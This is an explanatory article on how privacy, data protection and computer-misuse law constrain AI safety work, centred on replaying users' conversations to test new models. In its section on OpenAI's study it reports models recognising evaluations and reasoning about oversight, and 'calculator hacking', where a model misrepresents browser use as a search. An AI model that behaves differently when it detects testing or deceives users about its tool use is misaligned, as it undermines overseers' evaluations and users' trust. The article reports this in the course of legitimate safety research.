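# AI safety measures that may be illegal: privacy, data protection and computer-misuse law

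## What does it mean for an AI safety measure to be illegal?

Some technical measures that make AI systems safer can break laws on privacy, data protection and computer misuse. Typically, a developer's safety team wants routine access to users' conversations so that it can test the next model on them before release. A developer here is a company that builds an AI model and usually runs the service through which people use it. Real conversations are useful for testing because they are long and messy, and they contain situations that nobody on the team would think to invent. The company's lawyers object because users wrote those messages to get help with things like a tax form or a sick child, and some of the messages describe people who have never used the service. Nobody told the users or the people they described that the text would become test material.

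Similar conflicts arise with other measures. Testing on real conversations means giving a new model the prompts that users wrote to an older one and grading its answers. Monitoring means having software or people check users' exchanges with a model for dangerous use. Bias testing compares how a system treats different groups of people, so testers may need to know who is ill or who belongs to which religion. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. The most extreme measure is defensive action on other people's computers. A developer might, for example, disable a stranger's server because it is running a stolen copy of the developer's model.

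The consequences differ a good deal between these cases. Breaking into a computer is a crime that can lead to prison. A company that misuses personal data in the EU more often faces a data protection authority, which can order it to stop and fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaking a contract usually leads only to a claim by the other party.

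### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A chat log qualifies if it contains a name, an account number or enough detail to identify who wrote it. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *General data protection regulation (GDPR)*. An American developer with users in the EU therefore has to comply when it handles their data. The United Kingdom kept an amended version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

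Every use of personal data needs at least one of six legal bases, which Article 6 lists:

- the person's consent;
- the performance of a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation on the company;
- the protection of someone's life or other vital interests;
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- the legitimate interests of the company or of a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them.

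The European Data Protection Board, through which national data protection authorities coordinate their work, noted in an opinion on AI models that the GDPR does not rank these bases (EDPB, 2024). Consent is therefore no better in law than the others, and it is often impractical for safety work. Users can refuse or withdraw it at any time, and they cannot consent for other people they mention, such as a neighbour who is ill. A contract is also a weak basis, because the service can usually answer a user's question without keeping it for later safety tests. Developers therefore most naturally turn to legitimate interest.

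A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test. It must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs to process the data for that interest, and weigh the interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, sets out this test for AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Two can keep a secret* explains that, at the first step, the interest has to be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real and present rather than speculative. "Making AI safe" would probably be too vague, while "finding out before release whether the new model gives worse advice to suicidal users than the old one" is much closer to what the test requires.

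Necessity is harder to show. If the team could learn the same thing from invented conversations, or from a thousand real ones instead of ten million, it does not need the larger collection. The final balancing depends in large part on what users could reasonably expect when they typed their messages, and children's interests carry extra weight. People can also object under Article 21, and the company must then stop using their data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override their interests.

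The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the GDPR, name some activities that count as legitimate interests. These include preventing fraud and protecting networks and information systems against attack, in both cases to the extent strictly necessary. The recitals date from 2016 and do not mention testing AI models for dangerous behaviour. A developer can argue by analogy with these activities, and the analogy is good for monitoring that catches hackers but weaker for a general programme of pre-release tests.

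A legal basis is only the start, because the GDPR also sets principles for all processing. Under purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose, and it has to tell people what that purpose is when it obtains the data, as the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* puts it. The company may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, it has to consider:

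- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned;
- how sensitive the data are;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

The GDPR makes it easier to reuse personal data for scientific research, which it treats as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. A developer therefore has a reason to present its safety tests as research, but it would still have to show that they are.

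Under data minimisation, a company may use no more personal data than its purpose needs, and under storage limitation, it may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Both rules conflict with ordinary engineering habits. A safety team would like to keep a large set of conversations permanently so that it can compare this year's model with next year's, and it cannot always know in advance which conversations will matter.

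Stricter rules apply to special category data, which include information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual life. Article 9 forbids their use unless one of its exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and, where legislation provides for it, substantial public interest or scientific research. Legitimate interest is not one of them. People often tell chatbots about their health, and a developer whose stored conversations contain medical details needs both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception.

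The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but the threshold for anonymity is high. Pseudonymised conversations are still personal data if someone could link them back to a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Similarly, the EDPB considers a model trained on personal data to be anonymous only if the likelihood of getting those data out, by direct extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A team that fine-tunes a model on users' conversations may therefore have personal data in the model as well as in the logs.

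Data protection law can also require safety work. Article 25 of the GDPR obliges companies to take technical and organisational measures against the risks their processing poses to people's rights and freedoms. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a training chapter for data protection specialists, treats this as a legal duty to attend to safety. A developer that tests too little can breach the GDPR if its chatbot leaks one user's secrets to another or harms people through false statements about them. The developer still needs a legal basis for tests that use personal data.

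### Confidentiality of communications

Separate laws protect messages from being intercepted or read by outsiders. In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of the users concerned. Member states may legislate exceptions, for instance to fight crime, if these are necessary and proportionate. The directive has no general equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest ground, so a company that scans private messages for a good reason can comply with the GDPR and still break the confidentiality rules.

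Since December 2020 these rules have covered web-based messaging and email as well as telephone companies. EU law defines such services by the exchange of information between a limited number of persons. An ordinary chatbot conversation may well fall outside the prohibition, because that definition fits two friends on a messaging app better than one person typing to a model. The prohibition is more likely to cover an AI feature that reads messages between people in a messaging app.

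The American counterpart is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986. One part covers the interception of messages in transit, and another covers access to stored messages and their disclosure. The Act restricts what companies may do with users' communications, but it has several exceptions that matter to AI developers. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of the provider's own rights and property. A company may also make emergency disclosures to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury.

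These exceptions give American developers more room than European developers have. Federal law generally accepts the consent of one party to a communication, and companies try to obtain that consent through their privacy policies. De Mello Barreto acknowledges that lawyers often question whether a policy few people read is enough for consent, but still concludes that the Act generally leaves companies enough flexibility to monitor their services when they need to.

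### Computer misuse

Computer-misuse law protects computers and the data on them, whether or not the data concern a person. Its central idea is authorisation, which is permission to access a computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. It also punishes people who intentionally damage a computer by sending it harmful code. In practice, the Act covers nearly any computer with an internet connection. Victims who suffer enough loss can also sue under it.

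The UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 works in much the same way. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when the person has neither the right to control that kind of access nor consent from someone who does. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or are intended to impair it.

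Neither of the basic access offences requires an intention to do harm. A researcher who enters a hospital's system without permission can therefore commit an offence even if the aim is to warn the hospital about a weakness. A developer can attack its own model on its own machines without committing these offences, because it can authorise its own staff. Outside testers usually have permission to use a model through an ordinary account, but the account's terms may forbid attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Whether such attempts are an offence then depends on whether breaking the terms removes the tester's authorisation or only breaches a contract.

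### Limits on searches by the state

Constitutions restrict what governments may do, including what they may order companies to do for them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not bind a private company that searches its own service on its own initiative, a rule known as the private search doctrine. A company's search can count as a government search if officials sufficiently encourage it or take part in it. In keeping with this distinction, US law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they detect but does not require them to look for it.

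The EU Charter recognises private life and the protection of personal data as fundamental rights, and any law that limits them must be necessary and proportionate. Courts can strike down EU laws that fail this standard. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in the United Kingdom, and section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people in Canada against unreasonable search or seizure.

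### Five legal positions

The obstacle to a safety measure may be a criminal statute, an unmet condition, a doubtful interpretation or a promise to a customer. Each calls for a different remedy, so asking only whether the measure is "legal" is often not useful. The table distinguishes five positions a measure can be in.

| Legal position | Example | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outright | A developer breaks into a stranger's server to delete a stolen copy of its model. | A legislature, by creating an exception |
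| Allowed on conditions | A developer in the EU uses data on ethnic origin to correct bias in a hiring tool, under the safeguards of the EU AI Act. | The developer, by meeting the conditions |
| Uncertain | A developer relies on legitimate interest to test a new model on users' conversations. | A court, a regulator or a legislature |
| Barred only by contract | A safety team wants to study the prompts of a business customer to whom the developer has promised not to store them. | The developer and the customer |
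| Lawful if voluntary but not if the state compels it | A US company searches all its users' conversations for attempts to build biological weapons. | The state, by leaving the search to the company |

The safety team with the conversations cannot be sure that it is acting legally. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can support the development and deployment of AI models, but only after a case-by-case assessment, and a developer may not learn that its assessment was wrong until an authority says so. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a study of EU reform plans by the think tank CERRE, found that doubt about this legal basis for training had held back AI development in Europe. Testing is easier to defend than training because a test need not leave any trace in the model, but the necessity question is the same for both.

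EU legislators are trying to settle part of the matter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a report on a German AI news site, their text includes a new GDPR article that would let companies process personal data for the development and operation of AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. On a natural reading, "development" includes safety testing. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they process. The article is not yet law, since the European Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027 and must then negotiate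 with the other institutions.

The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal merely because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition. Under the narrower definition, some developers could have argued that pseudonymised conversation logs were outside the GDPR.

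Contractual bars are easy to mistake for legal ones. Many business customers buy AI services with zero data retention, a contract under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. A safety team whose test would breach such a contract may be told that the law forbids the test, although the customer could agree to it. Even if the customer agrees, data protection law also applies to the new use when the prompts contain personal data about people such as the customer's patients or employees.

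Legally requiring a company to run a safety check has opposite effects under the GDPR and US law. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is one of the six legal bases, so a clear statutory duty to run a check can make it easier to justify, provided that the statute is compatible with fundamental rights. In the United States, an order to search can turn a company's permitted search into a government search, which the Fourth Amendment restricts. The table row simplifies this point, because courts have not yet settled how much privacy people can expect in their conversations with AI. De Mello Barreto considers government-mandated blanket monitoring constitutionally suspect, though narrower duties might be upheld.

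The legal status of a single measure can also differ between users. Monitoring by an American company may be voluntary and lawful at home, subject to conditions for its European users, and a breach of its contract with a hospital that bought a service without data storage. Developers that offer one product worldwide then have to build separate versions of the measure or apply the strictest rule everywhere.

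### Why the EU AI Act does not override privacy law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the Union's main law on AI safety. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. It does not let developers use whatever data the tests need, because under Article 2(7), EU law on personal data, privacy and the confidentiality of communications still applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act. The Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive, apart from two stated exceptions.

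One exception is Article 4a, which covers the use of special category data to find and correct bias. The other is Article 59, which lets developers reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects inside a regulatory sandbox, a controlled test environment supervised by an authority. The present wording comes from the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 that is separate from the pending proposal on the GDPR. A law firm's comparison, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the bias exception was previously in Article 10(5) and covered only developers of high-risk systems. Legislators reopened this paragraph of the Act in 2026 and widened the exception for bias, but added none for safety testing or monitoring.

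The same regulation illustrates the tension. It bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce CSAM or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Recital 12 lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard and adds that developers who control their systems through a platform could follow and report cases of misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". The legislators encouraged developers to watch for misuse but left them to find a legal basis for doing so in other laws.

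The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, so a developer might argue that the AI Act itself supplies the legal basis. This argument has some force where the Act requires something specific that cannot be done without personal data, but it is much weaker for routine access to conversations. Under the GDPR, a law that serves as a legal basis should be clear and precise, and the people subject to it should be able to foresee its effects. A general duty to test a model and reduce its risks gives users little warning that staff may read what they wrote. The developer would also have to show that other test material would not suffice.

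A safety team that replays stored conversations to an unreleased model inside the company needs a legal basis under the GDPR before it opens any of them, even though the AI Act probably exempts this work. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also requires developers to carry out the exempted work in accordance with other applicable EU law, which includes the GDPR.

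## May a developer test new models on its users' conversations?

In the European Union, a developer can probably test an unreleased model on a limited sample of its users' conversations if it tells users, lets them refuse and removes identifying details. The developer's legal case is weakest for health and other special category data, because legitimate interest alone does not cover them. In the United States, the answer depends mostly on what the developer promised its users.

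### Why testers want real conversations

Testers usually examine a new model with prompts they wrote themselves or difficult prompts saved from earlier use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes three weaknesses of this approach. Test writers cover only the situations they think of. Prompts chosen for their difficulty show that a failure can happen but not how often it will. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

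*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment in which a separate copy of GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's models, judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of transcripts made by replaying real conversations to the model. In tests designed to catch scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass such tests and then misbehave with users. However, the copy relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, so better-written artificial tests might be harder to spot.

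Rare failures also require large samples. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that *n* conversations contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this number must be no higher than 0.05, which gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the tester therefore needs about 300,000. The chance of seeing it is only 63% in a sample of 100,000 and 1% in a sample of 1,000. The formula assumes that the conversations are independent of each other and that the tester recognises the failure whenever it appears.

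An audit usually needs more than one example to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice one only if it appeared at least ten times, so with about 700,000 samples they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. A developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

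This arithmetic can help a developer with data minimisation because it ties the sample size to a stated purpose. A team looking for failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000 can justify using 300,000 conversations, but that reason does not justify keeping every user conversation. However, the rarest failures may be the worst, and for those the formula supports almost unlimited collection. A regulator would have to ask whether another method, such as deliberate attacks on the model, could find those failures with less personal data. OpenAI recommends such methods for very rare failures and does not expect replayed conversations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

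### How OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations

OpenAI tests unreleased models with a method it calls deployment simulation. The team cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answer for misbehaviour. The team uses the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and later checks the forecast against real use.

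The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and several models of the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the frequency of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The results were useful but uneven:

- Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts managed 7 of 13.
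- Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.
- The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2.
- Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release, although the team established this only in retrospect.

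In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI described the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team had recorded them publicly in advance. But the paper, published in July, reports that the team revised its forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the results, and corrected two errors after seeing the results. Williams and colleagues therefore do not treat their statistical advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

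The privacy terms were fairly strict. The team used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's models. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying information before the tests began, and the paper reports only overall rates. These limits also affect accuracy, because people who allow such use may talk to ChatGPT about different things from those who refuse.

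In a separate study, OpenAI used AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, which can be a sign that the model did something wrong. The company again searched only the conversations of users whose settings allowed it. This method can reveal problems that are not on any list of forbidden behaviour, but it is more intrusive because the software has to assess the user as well as the model.

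### The legal basis for a replay test

A developer might want to replay 300,000 recent conversations with European users in the same way. Removing names and account numbers may not make them anonymous. If a message says that the only doctor in a named village is being treated for alcoholism, the doctor is easy to identify even without a name. Removing the details is itself a use of personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis before it starts.

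The most relevant guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), which the Irish data protection authority requested. It covers when an AI model is anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interest to develop or deploy a model, and what follows if the company used data unlawfully during development. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB counts all stages before deployment as development. A replay test is therefore part of developing the new model, even though it uses conversations from the old model's deployment.

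The developer can state a precise interest in measuring, before release, how often the new model will give dangerous or deceptive answers. To show necessity, it has to explain why less intrusive data would not be enough. OpenAI's study provides unusually direct evidence on this because it repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had explicitly agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free use of a chatbot.

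Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also picked the better of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A data protection authority could reasonably ask whether the clear gain in accuracy from private data matters for the developer's decision. A developer may not need its users' messages if it only wants to rank two models roughly, but it has a better argument for using them if it wants to know whether a serious failure has become twice as common. The authority could also ask about invented conversations, which a later section compares with real ones.

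The EDPB says that measures beyond what the GDPR already requires can tip the final balancing in the developer's favour. Its examples include replacing personal details with fake ones, waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to act, and offering an unconditional right to opt out from the start. OpenAI's setting for model improvement is an opt-out of this kind. If the setting is on by default, leaving it on would not count as consent under the GDPR, because consent requires a clear positive action.

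Unlawful testing has milder consequences than unlawful training. The EDPB notes that an authority can order a company to erase a dataset, or even a model, that it developed with unlawfully processed data. A model that has only answered replayed messages was not trained on them, so an authority would seldom have reason to order its deletion. It would have more reason if the developer then trained the model on the conversations in which it failed, which is a tempting way to fix the failures.

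### Compatibility with the original purpose

If the developer told users from the beginning that it would test future models on their conversations, testing is one of the original purposes and doesn't need to be compared with them. The description of the testing has to be specific. European data protection authorities advised in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" are usually too vague without more detail.

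If the developer collected the messages only to answer them, it must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The table shows how the test's five factors apply to replaying messages through a new model.

| Factor | In favour of compatibility | Against compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | The test examines the successor to the service the user chose. | The user wanted an answer and did not ask to help develop a product. |
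| Context and relationship | Many users know that developers learn from conversations. | Many people tell a chatbot things they would tell few other people. |
| Sensitivity of the data | Many conversations concern things like computer code or homework. | Some concern illness, sex or crimes. |
| Consequences for people | Software grades the new answers, and nobody makes a decision about the user. | A leak or a court order could expose the messages. |
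| Safeguards | The developer can remove identifiers, restrict access and delete the sample quickly. | Details in the text may still identify people. |

A carefully limited test has a fair chance of counting as a compatible purpose. The case is much weaker if staff read the conversations or if the developer had assured users that their messages would stay private. Even when the new purpose is compatible, Article 13(3) requires the developer to tell users about it before the test begins.

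The developer could instead argue that its test is scientific research, for which the law makes it easier to reuse data. A study such as OpenAI's, with a published method, recorded forecasts and reported errors, fits that description better than a routine check before each release. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes this argument easier by stating that commercial research can be scientific.

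Opinion 28/2024 does not settle the question. As A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out, the EDPB expressly excluded compatibility of purposes and special category data from the opinion. These are arguably the two hardest issues for a developer that wants to reuse conversations.

### Health data and people who never used the service

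Large samples of chats almost certainly contain special category data, so the developer also needs an Article 9 exception. The exception for information that people have manifestly made public does not cover an illness that a user describes in a private chat. A user who leaves a default setting on has not given explicit consent. The exceptions for research and substantial public interest depend on EU or national law, and national law differs between countries.

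In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. A developer therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by showing that most of the sample is harmless.

Filtering out conversations about health and similar subjects would remove some that safety teams particularly need. OpenAI's 20 categories include bad answers about self-harm and mental health, and answers that encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4 and later found 32.1. A developer that removed every conversation with a distressed user would lose much of its ability to measure such failures. The safest legal route is to get explicit consent from a smaller group of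 volunteers, though people in a crisis may be the least likely to volunteer.

Users' conversations also contain information about other people. A man who asks a chatbot how to support his sister with depression is normally covered by the GDPR's exemption for personal and household activities, but the developer is not. The sister has not seen the developer's privacy notice, does not know that it holds information about her and cannot opt out through her brother's account. Article 14 generally requires companies to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, with an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer would probably rely on the exception, since finding the sister to inform her would intrude further on her privacy. It would still have to protect her interests, for instance by replacing names and places before the test. Her lack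 of any real chance to object also counts against the developer when its interests are weighed against hers.

### Deletion requests and retention

Users can ask a developer to erase their data, and the developer normally has to respond within a month. Each deletion changes the test for a team that wants to run the same conversations through every new model. If the developer has removed every link between a conversation and an account, it may be unable to find the text that a user wants deleted. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a developer does not have to keep identifying information just to answer such requests, but it must be able to show that it cannot identify the user, and it must act if the user supplies enough information to find the data.

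A developer may not need a permanent archive of conversations to make good forecasts. Williams and colleagues found signs that the most recent conversations would give better forecasts than a sample spread over a long period. A developer could therefore draw a new sample before each release, which suits both storage limitation and accurate forecasting. In their study, they checked forecasts against real use over a period that ended 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. After such a check, a developer could keep the rates and delete the text, but it could no longer search old conversations when it later learned of a new kind of failure.

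Retention terms for consumers vary widely. In September 2025, OpenAI returned to its standard terms, under which it removes deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Other chats stay in the user's account. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. Someone who agrees to a setting about "improving the model" may therefore also be agreeing to much longer storage.

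### Business customers and zero data retention

When a bank or hospital buys access to a model, however, the customer usually decides why and how to use the personal data. Under the GDPR, the developer is then a processor, a company that handles data on the customer's behalf and may do so only on the customer's instructions. If the developer uses the prompts for its own safety tests, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis.

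Zero data retention goes further, because the developer has nothing to replay once it has answered a prompt. This is a sensible safeguard for the customer, but it gives the developer less evidence about how models behave in business use. Such use often involves agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a file system or a browser, and their failures can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat.

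OpenAI partly filled this gap with its own employees' work. It replayed about 120,000 of their coding tasks with the unreleased model, using another model to imitate the responses of files and networks so that no real systems could be damaged. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did little better than chance. Customers who kept records for this purpose could run similar tests on them and share only the results.

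### Pending changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus could settle the legal basis. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's original text of November 2025 contained a new Article 88c that allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. This wording would quite clearly have covered a replay test.

Member states explicitly opposed the article in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, and a compromise text of 21 May deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But by October they had included a similar provision in their negotiating position as Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*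 (2026). Germany's main complaint was about the protection of trade secrets, so its vote is only weak evidence of its view of the AI article.

People disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy organisation led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail over people's rights. It also objects that the added references to safeguards and the right to object only repeat existing duties. KIberblick argues that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest. KIberblick's reading fits that reference better, but noyb has a point that expressly mentioning AI would make it harder for an authority to reject a company's assessment.

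The proposal would help less with sensitive data. The member states' text would allow special category data only if they appear in the material incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. If a developer deliberately selected conversations about suicide for a safety test, the sensitive data in them would not be incidental.

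The text also contains a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. Anyone who processes such data on another company's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR. An outside research group might benefit if it received pseudonymised conversations for its own study, but the developer would not as long as it could still link them to its users.

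*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the groups in the European Parliament were still far apart on the reform in early October. Until the institutions agree, developers have to comply with the existing GDPR.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law that requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, so a developer can normally test models on its users' conversations if its privacy policy allows this and no special law applies. The policy matters because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises not to reuse conversations and then uses them to test a new model is deceiving its customers, even if its reasons are good. The FTC also warned in February 2024 that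 a company may break the law if it quietly changes its privacy policy to allow AI development with data it has already collected.

Children's data have stronger protection. If an online service targets children under 13 or knows that a user is under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires it to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay 25 million dollars to settle government claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. Amazon had justified keeping the recordings partly by the need to improve its speech recognition. A developer could expect similar scepticism if it kept children's chats for years because they might be useful in safety tests.

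Federal health privacy law mainly covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them. It generally does not cover what someone tells an ordinary chatbot about their symptoms, although it does apply when a hospital uses an AI service to process patients' records. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires consent for many uses of consumer health data that are not necessary for the service the person asked for. California gives consumers a right to have their data deleted and limits companies to uses that are reasonably necessary and proportionate, judged partly by what consumers would expect. A replay test in California therefore raises some of the same questions as in Europe.

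### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

Once a developer stores conversations, other people can try to get them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for using their articles to train its models, and they wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with the GDPR (Gülen, 2025, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*). The conflict is real, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for processing personal data only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound.

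The publishers also wanted to examine logs. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered it to produce the whole sample. She considered the privacy risk dealt with because identifying details would be removed and a protective order would restrict who could see the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

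In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations, which the company had only recently discovered (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). The publishers have also asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A developer facing a lawsuit therefore cannot simply delete conversations to protect its users, since it may be destroying evidence.

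OpenAI stated in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That figure, about one per 830,000 conversations, comes from OpenAI, which is a party to the case. The court had not yet decided the main copyright questions in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

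The case shows that a promise to use stored conversations only for safety cannot bind a court. OpenAI had kept these logs in the ordinary course of business, however, so the case is not evidence that safety testing caused the exposure. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample of 20 million excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and those of Enterprise customers. The firm added that it was unclear how thoroughly OpenAI had removed identifying details from the chats in the sample.

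### Weighing the two sides

Safety researchers can argue that users themselves have a strong interest in these tests. A new model will soon be answering millions of people, and its developer will discover its failures either before release, by testing it on old conversations, or after release, when they affect users. In a replay test, software can grade the responses, and the developer needs to learn only how often the model failed. Refusing to use real conversations also puts privacy at risk, since some of the failures that tests can reveal are leaks of personal information.

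Privacy advocates can reasonably reply that a user who asked for help with a divorce did not agree to take part in an experiment, and that the user's former spouse had no say at all. They can also point out that the word "safety" can cover almost any improvement to a commercial product, and that the company that benefits from the test also decides whether it is necessary. noyb similarly objects that the pending reform would reach people who have never been customers of an AI company and messages they wrote decades ago.

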